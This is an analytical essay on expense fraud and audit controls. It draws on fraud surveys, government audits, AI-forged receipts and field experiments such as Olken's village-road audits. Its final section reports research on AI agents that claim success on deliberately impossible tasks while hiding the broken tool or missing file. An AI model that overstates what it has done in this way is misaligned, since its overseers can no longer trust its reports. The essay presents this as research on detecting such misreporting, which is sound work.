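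The way ACFE selects cases probably raises the 18-month figure too. A fraud that costs $1,900 a month and ends after two months takes $3,800, so it is unlikely to be any examiner's largest case. The same fraud is much more likely to enter the study if it runs for two years. The figure therefore describes expense frauds that grew large enough to report, and many smaller ones may have ended sooner.

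### How employers find out

ACFE also asked how each employer first learned of the fraud. The answers cover all types of occupational fraud and aren't broken down for expense schemes. Tips revealed 43% of cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Automated transaction monitoring revealed 3%, slightly less than the 4% discovered by accident. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

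Software caught 3% of the frauds that were detected, but its share of all fraud is unknown because nobody knows how many went undetected. The figure also leaves out frauds that software prevents, for example by rejecting a duplicate receipt at submission. Frauds uncovered by automated monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 months for those uncovered by tips. Frauds that end early tend to be small and are likely to be missing from the study.

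Ignoring the base rate can make a control look more effective than it is. In ACFE's study, 71% of employee whistleblowers had received fraud awareness training and 29% had not, so ACFE reports that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. But 67% of organisations in the study trained their employees, so about two-thirds of whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. With this adjustment, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained employees to submit such a tip.

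### Do organisations with controls lose less?

For each of 18 controls, ACFE compared organisations that had the control when the fraud occurred with organisations that did not. Management review means that managers routinely examine accounts and transactions, and proactive data monitoring means that the organisation searches its records for anomalies. Some of the results were:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Median duration with and without it |
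|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 10 and 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% | 9 and 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 8 and 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 12 and 18 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% | 8 and 12 months |

Losses were 50% lower at organisations with a code of conduct, the same difference as for unannounced audits. It would be surprising if a document telling staff how to behave cut losses by as much as those audits, so this result is a reason to distrust the other rows too. All 18 controls are associated with lower losses, probably in part because well-run organisations have most of them at once, along with competent managers and orderly accounts. ACFE compares the controls one at a time, so the difference it reports for each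 control can include the effects of the others.

The organisations differ in size, since surprise audits took place at 52% of those with at least 100 employees but only 16% of smaller ones. The median loss varied only between $100,000 and $126,000 across the size groups, so size alone cannot explain much of the gap in losses. Differences in management are harder to rule out because the study does not measure them.

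The detection figures give another reason to doubt that data monitoring itself explains the 53% difference in median loss. Of the organisations, 49% had data monitoring, and automated monitoring first uncovered 3% of all the frauds. Even if all of those frauds were at organisations with data monitoring, it would have uncovered only about 6% of the frauds there, too few to halve the median loss by detection alone. Unless monitoring also deters employees, or gives internal auditors leads to frauds they are then credited with finding, much of the difference must come from something else about these organisations.

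A control can lower the median loss without saving any money. Suppose an employer without surprise audits discovers five frauds costing $50,000, $100,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000. The median is $150,000. If surprise audits had also found two small frauds costing $10,000 and $20,000, the median would have fallen to $100,000, although the five larger frauds would have cost just as much. Asking examiners for only their largest case reduces this effect but does not remove it, because some examiners had few cases to choose from.

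The study could also understate what controls achieve, because frauds that employees decided not to attempt leave no case files. On its website, ACFE describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, and the comparison can show only an association.

### Override and collusion

Segregation of duties is not among the 18 controls, so the study has no figures for organisations with and without it. The study does have information on two ways of defeating segregation.

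One is override, in which somebody bypasses an existing control. Examiners named override as the main weakness in 19% of cases and a lack of controls in 33%. Override covers any control, not only the separation of approval from payment. Still, the 19% figure suggests that formally dividing the work did not protect many of these employers from a person with enough authority to ignore the division.

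The other is collusion. Frauds by one person had a median loss of $55,000, those by two people $125,000, and those by three or more $324,000. ACFE suggests that accomplices can get past checks that stop a person acting alone, which would fit these figures. The median duration was 12 months in all three groups, but frauds with more people took money faster, at $4,600 a month for one person and $27,000 for three or more. If accomplices mainly helped to keep a fraud hidden, frauds with more people should have lasted longer.

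Large frauds may need or attract more people. A group also has access to more accounts than one employee. Of the accomplices, 29% were vendors, and an employee who colludes with a vendor may not need to corrupt any colleague. The losses show that collusive frauds are expensive, but not how much money segregation of duties saves when nobody colludes.

### How often a second person really checks

Auditors can test segregation of duties more directly by choosing transactions at random and asking for proof that a second person was involved. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, did this for its report *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008). Purchase cards are charge cards that federal employees use to buy goods and services for their agencies. The government pays the bank, so the employee does not claim the money back, but the agency still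 relies on an employee's account of what the purchase was for.

The auditors drew a random sample from almost $14 billion of purchases over $50, made between July 2005 and June 2006. They tested whether somebody had properly authorised each purchase and whether a person other than the cardholder had received the goods. The standard for receipt was not strict, since another person's initials on a packing slip were enough. They estimated these failure rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

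| Test | All purchases over $50 | Purchases over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No proper authorisation | 15% (8–23%) | 35% (26–45%) |
| No independent receipt | 34% (25–44%) | 30% (21–39%) |
| Failed at least one test | 41% (31–51%) | 48% (38–58%) |

By subtraction, about 8% of all purchases failed both tests, so the agency could not prove that anyone except the cardholder had been involved in them. Larger purchases failed the authorisation test more often, partly because the rules also required competing quotes for them.

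The audit measured how often a required second check left no record, and it did so better than the case files can. None of these figures is a fraud rate, because an employee might have bought a printer that the office needed and forgotten to have a colleague sign for it. The General Services Administration, which manages the card programme, objected that some of the unauthorised purchases were still appropriate. GAO replied that it was testing the control, and it did not estimate the total amount of fraud.

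In some cases, the check was missing or was only a formality. A postmaster used his card to subscribe to two internet dating services. Those were the only charges on his statements for 15 months, and his approving official approved every one. At the Forest Service, a purchasing agent wrote about 180 cheques, worth $642,000 in total, to a boyfriend with whom she shared a bank account. She also coordinated the agency's card programme. The fraud lasted six years and ended only when a whistleblower contacted the inspector general.

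In another case, the General Services Administration paid for breakfast at a conference, and 16 of the 18 attendees also claimed a breakfast allowance. Each claim would have looked normal on its own, and only a comparison with the card records showed that the government had already paid. The claims totaled $380, and the auditors called them only potentially fraudulent because they could not establish intent.

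### The cost of checking every claim

In 2009 a newspaper published leaked details of British MPs' expenses, and four members later went to prison. Parliament handed the expenses system to a new body, the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which checked every claim before paying it instead of auditing a sample. The National Audit Office's *The payment of MPs' expenses* (2011) reports the results of IPSA's first year.

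IPSA processed 134,696 claim lines (single items on a claim form) between May 2010 and March 2011. It rejected about 2,900, or 2%, worth £205,000. The rejection rate fell as MPs became used to the rules, and from January 2011 it was 0.5%. The rejections included simple mistakes. IPSA also sent 8–10% of claims back for clarification or more evidence, and eventually paid most of them.

The rejection rate is not directly comparable with the 41% failure rate for purchase cards, because the American auditors counted missing proof as a failure, while IPSA rejected a claim only after the MP had a chance to supply the proof. IPSA's rate may also be low partly because the checkers missed errors. When IPSA reviewed claims it had already approved, it found errors in 1% to 5% of them each month from January to April 2011. If those reviews were representative, the checkers approved more mistaken claims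 than they rejected, although some of the mistakes may have been clerical.

By May 2011 each claim line cost IPSA £15.86 to process, down from about £40 the previous August. MPs and their staff spent time worth about another £13 on each item. About 38% of claims were for less than £15.86. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, called this striking in UK Parliament's *Public Accounts Committee publishes report on IPSA* (2011) and described the scheme as expensive to run.

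However, skipping a check would have saved less than £15.86, because more than half of that sum was overheads, such as offices and management. The validation checks cost £2.34 per line. Validation still cost about £436,000 a year, roughly twice the value of the claims IPSA rejected in its first year.

Whether this was a waste depends on what MPs would have claimed without the checks, which nobody could observe. Spending on expenses fell by £14.5 million compared with the previous scheme, but much of the fall came from delays in hiring staff and the abolition of a communications budget. The National Audit Office could not conclude that the fall was a real gain in efficiency. Some of it may also have come from MPs paying costs themselves. In the Office's survey, 90% of the MPs who replied said they had not claimed everything they were entitled to, and 41% said they had held back claims for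 fear of publication. Strict controls can therefore lead to expense records that understate the cost of the work.

The auditors urged IPSA to check claims according to risk, as other employers did, because it had found so little abuse. IPSA was reluctant because it thought it did not yet know enough about normal spending to choose a sample, and it worried about public confidence. The disagreement is an example of the commitment problem in the inspection game, where successful audits find almost nothing, so managers want fewer of them. A low rejection rate when every claim is fully checked does not guarantee a low rate under lighter checking. IPSA could have found out whether the rate stayed low by continuing to check a random sample of the claims it considered safe.

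### Claims split to stay under a limit

Because checking costs money, most organisations check small claims less carefully, which gives employees a reason to split large ones. Suppose an employer asks for receipts only above $75. An employee can enter a $140 dinner as a $70 meal and $70 of refreshments, and neither claim will need a receipt. Employees can also invent or inflate costs that fall under the limit. U.S. Bank's *5 ways to prevent expense report fraud* lists exaggerated out-of-pocket costs that need no receipt as a common form of overstatement.

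GAO documented a much larger split purchase, in which a US Department of Agriculture employee bought a Toyota Land Cruiser. His cheques had a printed limit of $25,000, so he wrote two for that amount and a third for $7,811. He told his supervisor that he had deliberately broken the department's rules on buying vehicles, which he considered too cumbersome. His managers took no action when they learned of it.

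The car appears to have reached the overseas office that asked for it, so a split payment is evidence that somebody avoided a control, but not of theft. Small claims can also have innocent causes. From March 2011, IPSA gave a shorter check to claim sheets totalling less than £30. An MP could have exploited this by spreading items over several sheets, but MPs already had to use separate forms for up to six budgets, which would produce small sheets without any intent to avoid scrutiny.

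Software can look for splits by adding up payments from the same person to the same seller over a few days. This would easily have linked the three Toyota cheques, but a dinner entered under two descriptions is harder to detect if there is no receipt to name the restaurant. The American auditors found split purchases this way but did not estimate how common the practice was, and the case files do not give a rate either.

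### Receipts made with AI

Image generators have made it easy to produce a convincing receipt, and companies that sell expense software have published dramatic figures on these fakes. AppZen, whose software audits expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By September their share was about 14%, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025) from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountancy institute. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%.

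The PYMNTS headline *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* overstates AppZen's finding. The 71% figure is a share of the fake documents that AppZen caught, and much expense fraud uses real documents.

The counts behind the percentage are modest. AppZen found 1,471 AI-generated receipts, totalling $148,143, from 745 employees at 174 companies, or about $100 per receipt and $200 per employee. The company's co-founder says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain an extremely small share of all receipts. The company's data indicate that earlier forgers used templates, so part of the increase may come from the same kind of people switching tools. The total number of fakes could have stayed level while the AI share rose from zero to 70.8%. The zero in March 2025 might also mean only that the software could not yet recognise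 AI-generated images.

Surveys suggest a far larger problem. *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026), by Emburse, another seller of expense software, covers a survey of 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain. Of the Americans, 40% said they had made a fake receipt with AI. That includes 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who recreated a lost receipt. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* puts the share across both countries at 34%.

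These figures are hard to reconcile with AppZen's. Its software caught an average of about four employees at each company where it found any AI-generated receipts. If 34% of employees had forged one, a company with four forgers would have only about a dozen employees, and buyers of an enterprise platform are presumably much larger. The software may miss most of the fakes, especially since the survey counts anyone who has ever made one. The respondents may also not be typical employees, or some may have misunderstood the question. The University of Technology Sydney's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 24% of employees admitted to expense fraud of any kind.

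Both companies gain if employers worry about forged receipts. AppZen's sales page *AI-generated fake receipts* claims that "only AppZen is adapting to catch these scams". The companies' figures may still be accurate, but neither set shows what proportion of expense claims contain a forged receipt, which an employer would need to know.

### What a receipt is worth when anyone can forge one

A receipt from the claimant is useful evidence only if honest people can produce one more easily than dishonest people can. Suppose that 2% of claims are false, that 98% of honest claims come with a receipt, and that 20% of false claims come with a convincing fake. Among claims with receipts, only about 0.4% are then false. If AI allows 95% of false claims to carry a convincing receipt, that share rises to 1.9%, nearly the original 2%, so a complete file gives the employer almost no evidence that the claim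 is honest.

Easy forgery also means that employers must audit more claims to deter fraud. In the earlier example of concealment, the employer had to audit 20% of claims when a claimant could pay $10 to alter the evidence. If the alteration is free, the employer must audit 25%. The quality of the fakes matters more than their price, because a free forgery that also halves the chance of exposure raises the required rate to 50%.

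Employers can respond by examining receipt images more closely, or by relying on evidence that the claimant never handles. ICAEW recommends comparing receipts with what the company knows about where employees were and what they were doing at the time. IPSA paid suppliers directly or issued payment cards for some costs, and calculated that these methods could cover up to 71% of MPs' expenses. They also reduce the need to replace lost receipts, and 6% of Emburse's American respondents said they had faked a receipt because they had lost the real one.

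A payment record can be authentic without showing why the money was spent. The postmaster's dating subscriptions appeared on genuine bank statements. Under the old parliamentary scheme, auditors found £11.3 million of MPs' expenses that were within the rules but lacked enough evidence to confirm a parliamentary purpose, according to Accountancy Age's *Commons authorities defend expenses audit qualification* (2010).

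## Field experiments on people who report their own work and costs

There appears to be no randomised experiment on employees' expense claims. The nearest one, *Situational Deterrence and Claim Padding*, tested whether a letter about the punishment for insurance fraud would discourage policyholders at four insurance companies from padding their claims for thefts at home. It did not vary how the claims were checked.

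Researchers have varied the checks in other settings, including a telephone fundraising company, village road projects and pollution audits. In each setting, people reported work, costs or measurements that the recipient had not witnessed, and they could gain by reporting falsely. The researchers also had a separate measurement of what had happened, which an expense department usually lacks. Where stricter checks were assigned at random, good management cannot easily explain the results, though it might explain the differences between organisations in ACFE's case files.

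### Fundraisers who reported their own pledges

The experiment most like an expense audit took place in 1994 at a company that raised money for charities by telephone. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues analysed the company's records and surveyed its staff (*Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, 2002).

Callers at 16 sites earned a base salary plus a bonus that depended on how many pledges they reported. The company relied on these reports because donations took weeks or months to arrive and its computers could not link a donation to the caller who had obtained it. To catch invented pledges, head office telephoned a sample of the donors within hours. If a donor denied making a pledge, the company deducted it from the caller's bonus at the end of the week. Callers knew about these call-backs but not how many there were.

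Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had cut the share of pledges it checked from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. In June 1994 it went down to 5% at 12 of the sites. At the other four it secretly raised the share to 25%, to get an accurate count of false pledges, but told callers and their supervisors about only some of the results. To the staff, the audit rate therefore looked like this:

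| Site | Before June | First half of the experiment | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The company chose the four sites because their donations and disowned pledges tended to rise and fall together, and it assigned these rates to the sites at random. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew that an experiment was under way.

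Some donors who disown a pledge did make it but later changed their minds. The company therefore counted a call as suspicious only if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or said they had only asked for information. Some of these cases could still be honest misunderstandings, so the company did not punish a caller heavily for a few suspicious calls, although it could dismiss someone with unusually many.

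Across all the sites, there were about two suspicious calls for every 100 pledges that donors confirmed. When the visible audit rate was zero, there were about three more per 100 than when it was 25%. The increases at the rates in between were smaller and uneven, at 0.6 per 100 for a 2% rate, 1.9 for 5% and 0.2 for 10%. Only the rates at the four experimental sites were assigned at random. The 25% rate had applied everywhere many months earlier, so comparisons with it may also reflect other changes at the company.

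Nagin and colleagues then followed 156 individual callers at the four sites. For each suspicious call that the company discovered but did not reveal, the caller made about 1.3 suspicious calls the following week. This figure overstates the response, because a caller who invents pledges one week would probably have invented some the next week anyway. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, using only the differences created by the assigned audit rates and comparing each caller with their own record in other weeks. By this estimate, over the whole experiment, each undisclosed suspicious call led to about 0.7 more the next week.

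At site D, where the visible rate fell to zero, suspicious calls rose from 81 to 124 between the first and second weeks, while calls on which donors had changed their minds fell from 40 to 27. If bad luck had caused the increase in suspicious calls, both kinds should have risen.

Nobody told the callers at site D that the company had stopped reporting false pledges, but the deductions disappeared from their pay. One caller could not have concluded much from a single week without deductions. By the researchers' rough calculation, a caller who invented four pledges a week had a one-in-four chance of such a week even at an audit rate of 10%. But the chance that three such callers would all have one was only 1.6%, so a short conversation at work could have revealed the change. An employer that keeps its audit rate secret should expect claimants to share what they observe.

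### Most callers did not take the opportunity

At site D, 16 of the 39 surveyed callers made more suspicious calls in the second week than in the first. Probably fewer than 16 were responding to the missing checks, because suspicious calls also rose for 9 of the 27 callers at site C, where the visible audit rate had not changed. In a typical week of the experiment, the median caller made almost no suspicious calls, while a caller at the 95th percentile made about three to ten.

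The deterrence condition predicts far more cheating than this. A caller caught inventing a pledge usually lost only the bonus it had earned, which is close to no fine at all. With no fine, only a check on every pledge should deter a purely self-interested caller. Cheating also paid, since callers with one suspicious call in the week of the survey earned about $41 a month more than callers with none, or roughly 5% of average earnings. Yet suspicious calls remained rare when the company checked between a tenth and a quarter of pledges. The possibility of dismissal may have deterred some callers, but many probably did not want to cheat.

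Nagin and colleagues asked callers whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among callers with below-average opinions of the company, each undisclosed suspicious call in the first week was associated with 1.6 in the second, compared with 0.9 among the rest. Opinions were not assigned at random, so this is a correlation, but it fits the idea that employees find it easier to cheat a company they resent.

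Callers who expected to have trouble finding an equivalent job responded more strongly to undisclosed suspicious calls, with 1.3 the following week against 0.7 for callers who thought another job would be easy to find. This also contradicts the theory, under which callers with more to lose from dismissal should be more careful. The researchers speculate that some of these callers had poor job prospects because they were impulsive, which would also make them more likely to cheat when they could.

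The company paid about what its staff could earn elsewhere and had high turnover, and callers spoke to each donor only once. Long-serving employees with more attachment to their employer might cheat less. The uneven spread of cheating among callers is a safer finding to apply to expense claims. If a few people file most of the false claims, a random audit has many chances to catch each of them, and its results provide little evidence about the honesty of everyone else.

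### Changing the pay instead of the checks

In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) also studied fundraisers, but varied how they were paid. They hired 81 people in Chicago to work a single shift phoning people for a charity. The call list mixed past donors with strangers from the telephone directory. Callers had to ring every number in order and tick a box for the outcome, such as "no answer". Calls to past donors produced a pledge 7.1% of the time and calls to strangers only 0.6%, so callers had an obvious temptation to skip the strangers and tick a box anyway.

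After each shift, the researchers compared the ticked boxes with the telephone's independent record of which numbers the caller had dialled and how long each call had lasted. The callers had no particular reason to expect the comparison.

Some callers earned a flat $12 an hour. Others earned $16 if they raised more money than a co-worker and $8 if they raised less. The competition increased productivity but also led to considerable cheating, such as skipping strangers and leaving them for co-workers. In a third group, the researchers kept the competition but unexpectedly doubled the base wage to $16. Cheating fell substantially, and callers raised more money.

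Even under competitive pay, almost nobody struck past donors off the list to damage a co-worker's chances, and there was no evidence that callers misrepresented their output, although the researchers had made this easy to do. Callers may have seen the higher wage as a gift and wanted to repay it, which is how Flory and colleagues interpret the result. This supports Wells's advice to set a generous travel allowance, but the higher wage was a surprise during a single shift, so it is unclear whether the effect would last once employees took the higher pay for granted.

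### Village roads and the certainty of an audit

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of making an audit certain. His experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel using a government grant of around $8,800. In each village, a team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and reported the spending. The reported total had to match the grant, so a team that kept some of the money had to overstate its costs.

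Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Before construction began, Olken arranged for 283 of the villages to be told that auditors would definitely come. He assigned the audits at random to whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other, and those not due for an audit might have worried that they would get one too.

To estimate what each road had really cost, engineers dug ten holes at random points along it and measured the layers of material, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Even honest builders lose some material, for example when sand blows off a truck. So Olken had four short test roads built with measured amounts of material, and used the losses on those roads to adjust his estimates.

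In villages without the promised audit, the engineers' estimate could not account for 27.7% of the reported spending on the road. In villages with the promised audit, the missing share was 19.2%, which is 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%, lower. This difference is not very precise, since a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time even if audits had no effect. One statistical adjustment reduces it to 4.8 points. With smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls included, the reduction is about 9 points under every adjustment Olken tried.

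The threat of the audit seems to have caused the reduction. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits. Some villages had already received a first audit during construction, and they did no better than villages still waiting for theirs.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing with an audit rate of 100%, for reasons that also apply to expense departments. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept their daily ledger properly, 38% had broken the purchasing rules, and 17% lacked some receipts. Findings like these seldom prove theft, so the auditors were unlikely to recognise a false claim even though they were certain to check.

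Penalties were also weak. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and an official caught stealing usually had to return the money in public. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, Olken estimated that audits reduced the missing share to about 6%.

Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. IPSA could not calculate this for MPs' expenses because it had no comparable group of MPs whose claims it left unchecked.

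### Asking the villagers

Olken also tested two ways of involving ordinary villagers, which roughly correspond to a tip line. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In others, the team attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation. Neither had a clear effect on missing spending overall, and the estimated reductions were only two or three percentage points.

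Invitations to the meetings reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Labourers who came had a personal reason to ask about wages that officials had claimed in their names, whereas a thinner layer of rocks harmed everyone a little. Comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools sent them home with children. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, they had no effect and the comments were more favourable, probably because the heads gave the forms to their friends. Similarly, a company that lets managers decide who hears about its tip line risks having them tell mainly their friends.

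In *Monitoring Corruption*, a later study that builds on the same experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that involving villagers reduced missing spending substantially, but only where no audit was due. Villagers may have left the checking to the auditors. So when an organisation combines two controls that each work alone, their effects may not add up.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

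The auditors in Java worked for the government that was paying for the roads. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must file a yearly report by an outside auditor, but each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so one who reports high pollution may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

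To find out how reliable the ordinary audits were, the researchers sent engineers to some of the factories that still chose their own auditors. Towards the end of the study's second year, the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The engineers found that 59% of factories exceeded the limit and only 19% were just below it. Their measurements ruled out careful emissions control as the main reason so many reported readings fell just below the limit.

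The low fees also suggest that many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

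- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund paid it than when the factory did. So the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

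The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which face the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because many of these factories had started far above it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution levels under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay change had an effect of its own. But the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor, and auditors known for leniency would still win business.

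Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of the particle readings as just below the limit, but the engineers measured only 14% in that range.

The closest parallel in an expense system is an accountant who has to approve the claims of an executive with power over the accountant's career. The Gujarat reform suggests not letting claimants choose who checks their claims, and having someone else re-check a sample of the approved ones.

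### How checking one line moves misreporting to another

Tax authorities can compare some figures on a tax return with outside records, but not others. A firm's sales often appear in its customers' records, while many of its costs are harder to verify. Ecuador's tax authority notified firms whose reported revenue was lower than other parties' records implied. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the firms responded. The study was a natural experiment, in which the researchers analysed a government policy and did not assign the notices at random.

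Most firms did not respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and matched the outside figure when the notice stated it. They also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue according to Carrillo and colleagues, so the government collected very little additional tax.

A firm might wait for its reported sales to be corrected before claiming higher costs, because higher sales make those costs more believable. Suppose it reports sales of $100,000 and costs of $95,000, for a profit of $5,000. The tax authority then shows that sales were $150,000. Correcting only that figure would raise the firm's profit to $55,000, but if it also adds $48,000 of false costs, its profit rises to just $7,000. Its total costs of $143,000 would have looked absurd next to sales of $100,000, but they look normal next to sales of $150,000.

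Some of the extra costs may have been real, because a firm that hides a sale may also hide what it paid for the goods. Either way, the government can verify the sales but not the costs.

If a new check removes an amount x of false claims from one expense category, and a share d of that amount reappears in other categories, the employer saves (1 − d)x, less the cost of the check. Suppose an airline starts sending its receipts directly to the employer, which ends $50 of padding on fares. If employees respond as the Ecuadorian firms did, with d at 0.96, they add $48 to taxis and meals. The employer then saves $2 before the cost of the check, although an audit of airfares alone would show a saving of $50.

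The villages Olken studied show a milder version of the problem. They reported prices accurately, and all the missing money was in the quantities. The price of a load of gravel is easy to check, but the loads are much harder to count once they are part of a road. The auditors also did not look at who got the paid jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have worked on the road for pay, compared with an average of 30% across all households. Olken found some evidence that officials were using the jobs as a substitute for theft, although the relatives may have been good workers. For instance, relatives of village officials were more likely to get the better-paid skilled work.

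The displacement in Java was only partial, since total missing spending fell. Auditors inspected both the accounts and the road, which probably left officials with few equally good ways to take money, whereas firms in Ecuador could shift nearly all their misreporting to the cost line. This suggests that an employer should either check whole claims or choose at random which lines to check after the employee has submitted the form. A fixed allowance would suit lines that nobody can verify. Carrillo and colleagues similarly conclude that outside records could become more useful as they cover more transactions and as authorities get better at checking the remaining figures.

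### The retracted study of signatures

In a much-cited 2012 paper, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. This seemed to offer employers a far cheaper control than any audit, since they could move the signature on their expense forms at no cost. The paper included two laboratory experiments and a field experiment at a car insurer that asked customers for their current odometer readings. Drivers had a reason to understate their mileage, because driving more can raise the premium. According to the paper, customers who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles of driving, or roughly 10% more, than those who signed at the bottom.

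In 2020 the same researchers, with two colleagues, published several attempts to repeat the laboratory result, all of which failed. They also noticed that the two groups of drivers had very different odometer readings before anyone signed anything, which should not happen with random assignment. They published the insurance data with the new paper, allowing others to examine it.

In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the data. Many real drivers cover moderate distances and few cover very long ones. In this file, every distance from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. People tend to round their odometer readings, but the second set of readings showed no sign of rounding. The journal retracted the paper the following month. A fraud examiner might use the same tests on a suspicious set of mileage claims.

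The retraction removes the main field evidence that moving a signature makes people report more honestly when money is at stake, but it does not show that every honesty prompt is useless. *Collective Honesty?* compared people who signed at the top with people who did not sign at all, and found an effect for individuals. That result supports asking for a signature but does not show where it should go. In *Honesty Nudges*, Le Maux and Necker (2023) asked 1,744 people to guess where a wheel would stop and then report whether they were right, so that an improbably high success rate would reveal lying. They found that the effect of a prompt varied with its content but not with its timing.

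The stakes in these games are small compared with a padded expense account, and the participants have no history with an employer. An expense form can reasonably include a declaration, which also makes it harder for an employee to claim later that they didn't know the rules. There is no good evidence that a declaration could replace any of the checks.

### Audit rates, measurement and the fear of a penalty

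None of these experiments identifies the best audit rate. The fundraising company compared a few rates at four sites, and the clearest increase in false pledges came when the visible rate fell to zero. Olken compared rates of 4% and 100%, and thought that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit at a much lower cost, partly because the fundraising results suggest that each additional check adds less. Employers can use this evidence to argue against abolishing audits, but not to choose between checking 5% and 20% of claims.

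The case for independent measurement is stronger. The villages' accounts matched their grants exactly, and nearly all the factories' reported particle readings were within the legal limit. Somebody discovered the false reports only by digging up part of the road or measuring the factory's emissions again. Such measurements detect a false report whatever the claimant believes about them. The callers in Chicago did not know that anyone would check the telephone records, but the records still showed that their reports were false.

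The changes to the auditors' incentives relied only partly on the threat of punishment. Random assignment and central payment removed a reward for false reports, which could work even on an auditor who never thinks about punishment. Re-measurements and accuracy pay meant that an auditor could lose money or future work by filing a false report. Because the researchers tested these changes as a package, nobody knows how much of the 80% reduction would remain without that threat. The factories' cuts in pollution depended more directly on penalties. The regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study, so they had reason to worry about an accurate report. In Ecuador, most firms did nothing after learning that the authorities had found a discrepancy.

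The fundraising company's call-backs would have been of some use even if they had deterred no one, because the company stopped paying for each false pledge it found. The audits in Java would have been of very little use without deterrence. Officials stole less because they expected an audit, and the auditors mostly found incomplete paperwork when they came. If the officials had not cared about embarrassment, elections or prosecution, the government would have spent $335 per village and learned little except that half the villages kept poor ledgers.

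## How often AI agents overstate what they have done

Olken's engineers had to dig holes in a village road to find out what it had really cost. An AI agent can be easier to test, because a researcher controls everything it works with and can make a task impossible in advance. If the agent then reports success, the report is false. There is less evidence from agents in real use, and it consists mostly of cases that somebody happened to notice.

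### Tasks that no agent could finish

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle built in, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They took the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition compares two verdicts on the same task:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the execution log. The function Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when the report indicates success and the log indicates failure. The formula does not include intent, so despite its name, "upward deception" covers overstated completion whatever the cause.

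The researchers had created the obstacles, so they knew what an honest report should mention. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the reports, counting a report as honest if the agent mentioned the obstacle or disclosed the real source of its answer.

| Task | Obstacle | What counted as overstating | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a file | The tool for reading files is broken | Answering without mentioning the problem | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
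| Answer a question from a file | The file lacks the answer | Answering without mentioning the problem | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
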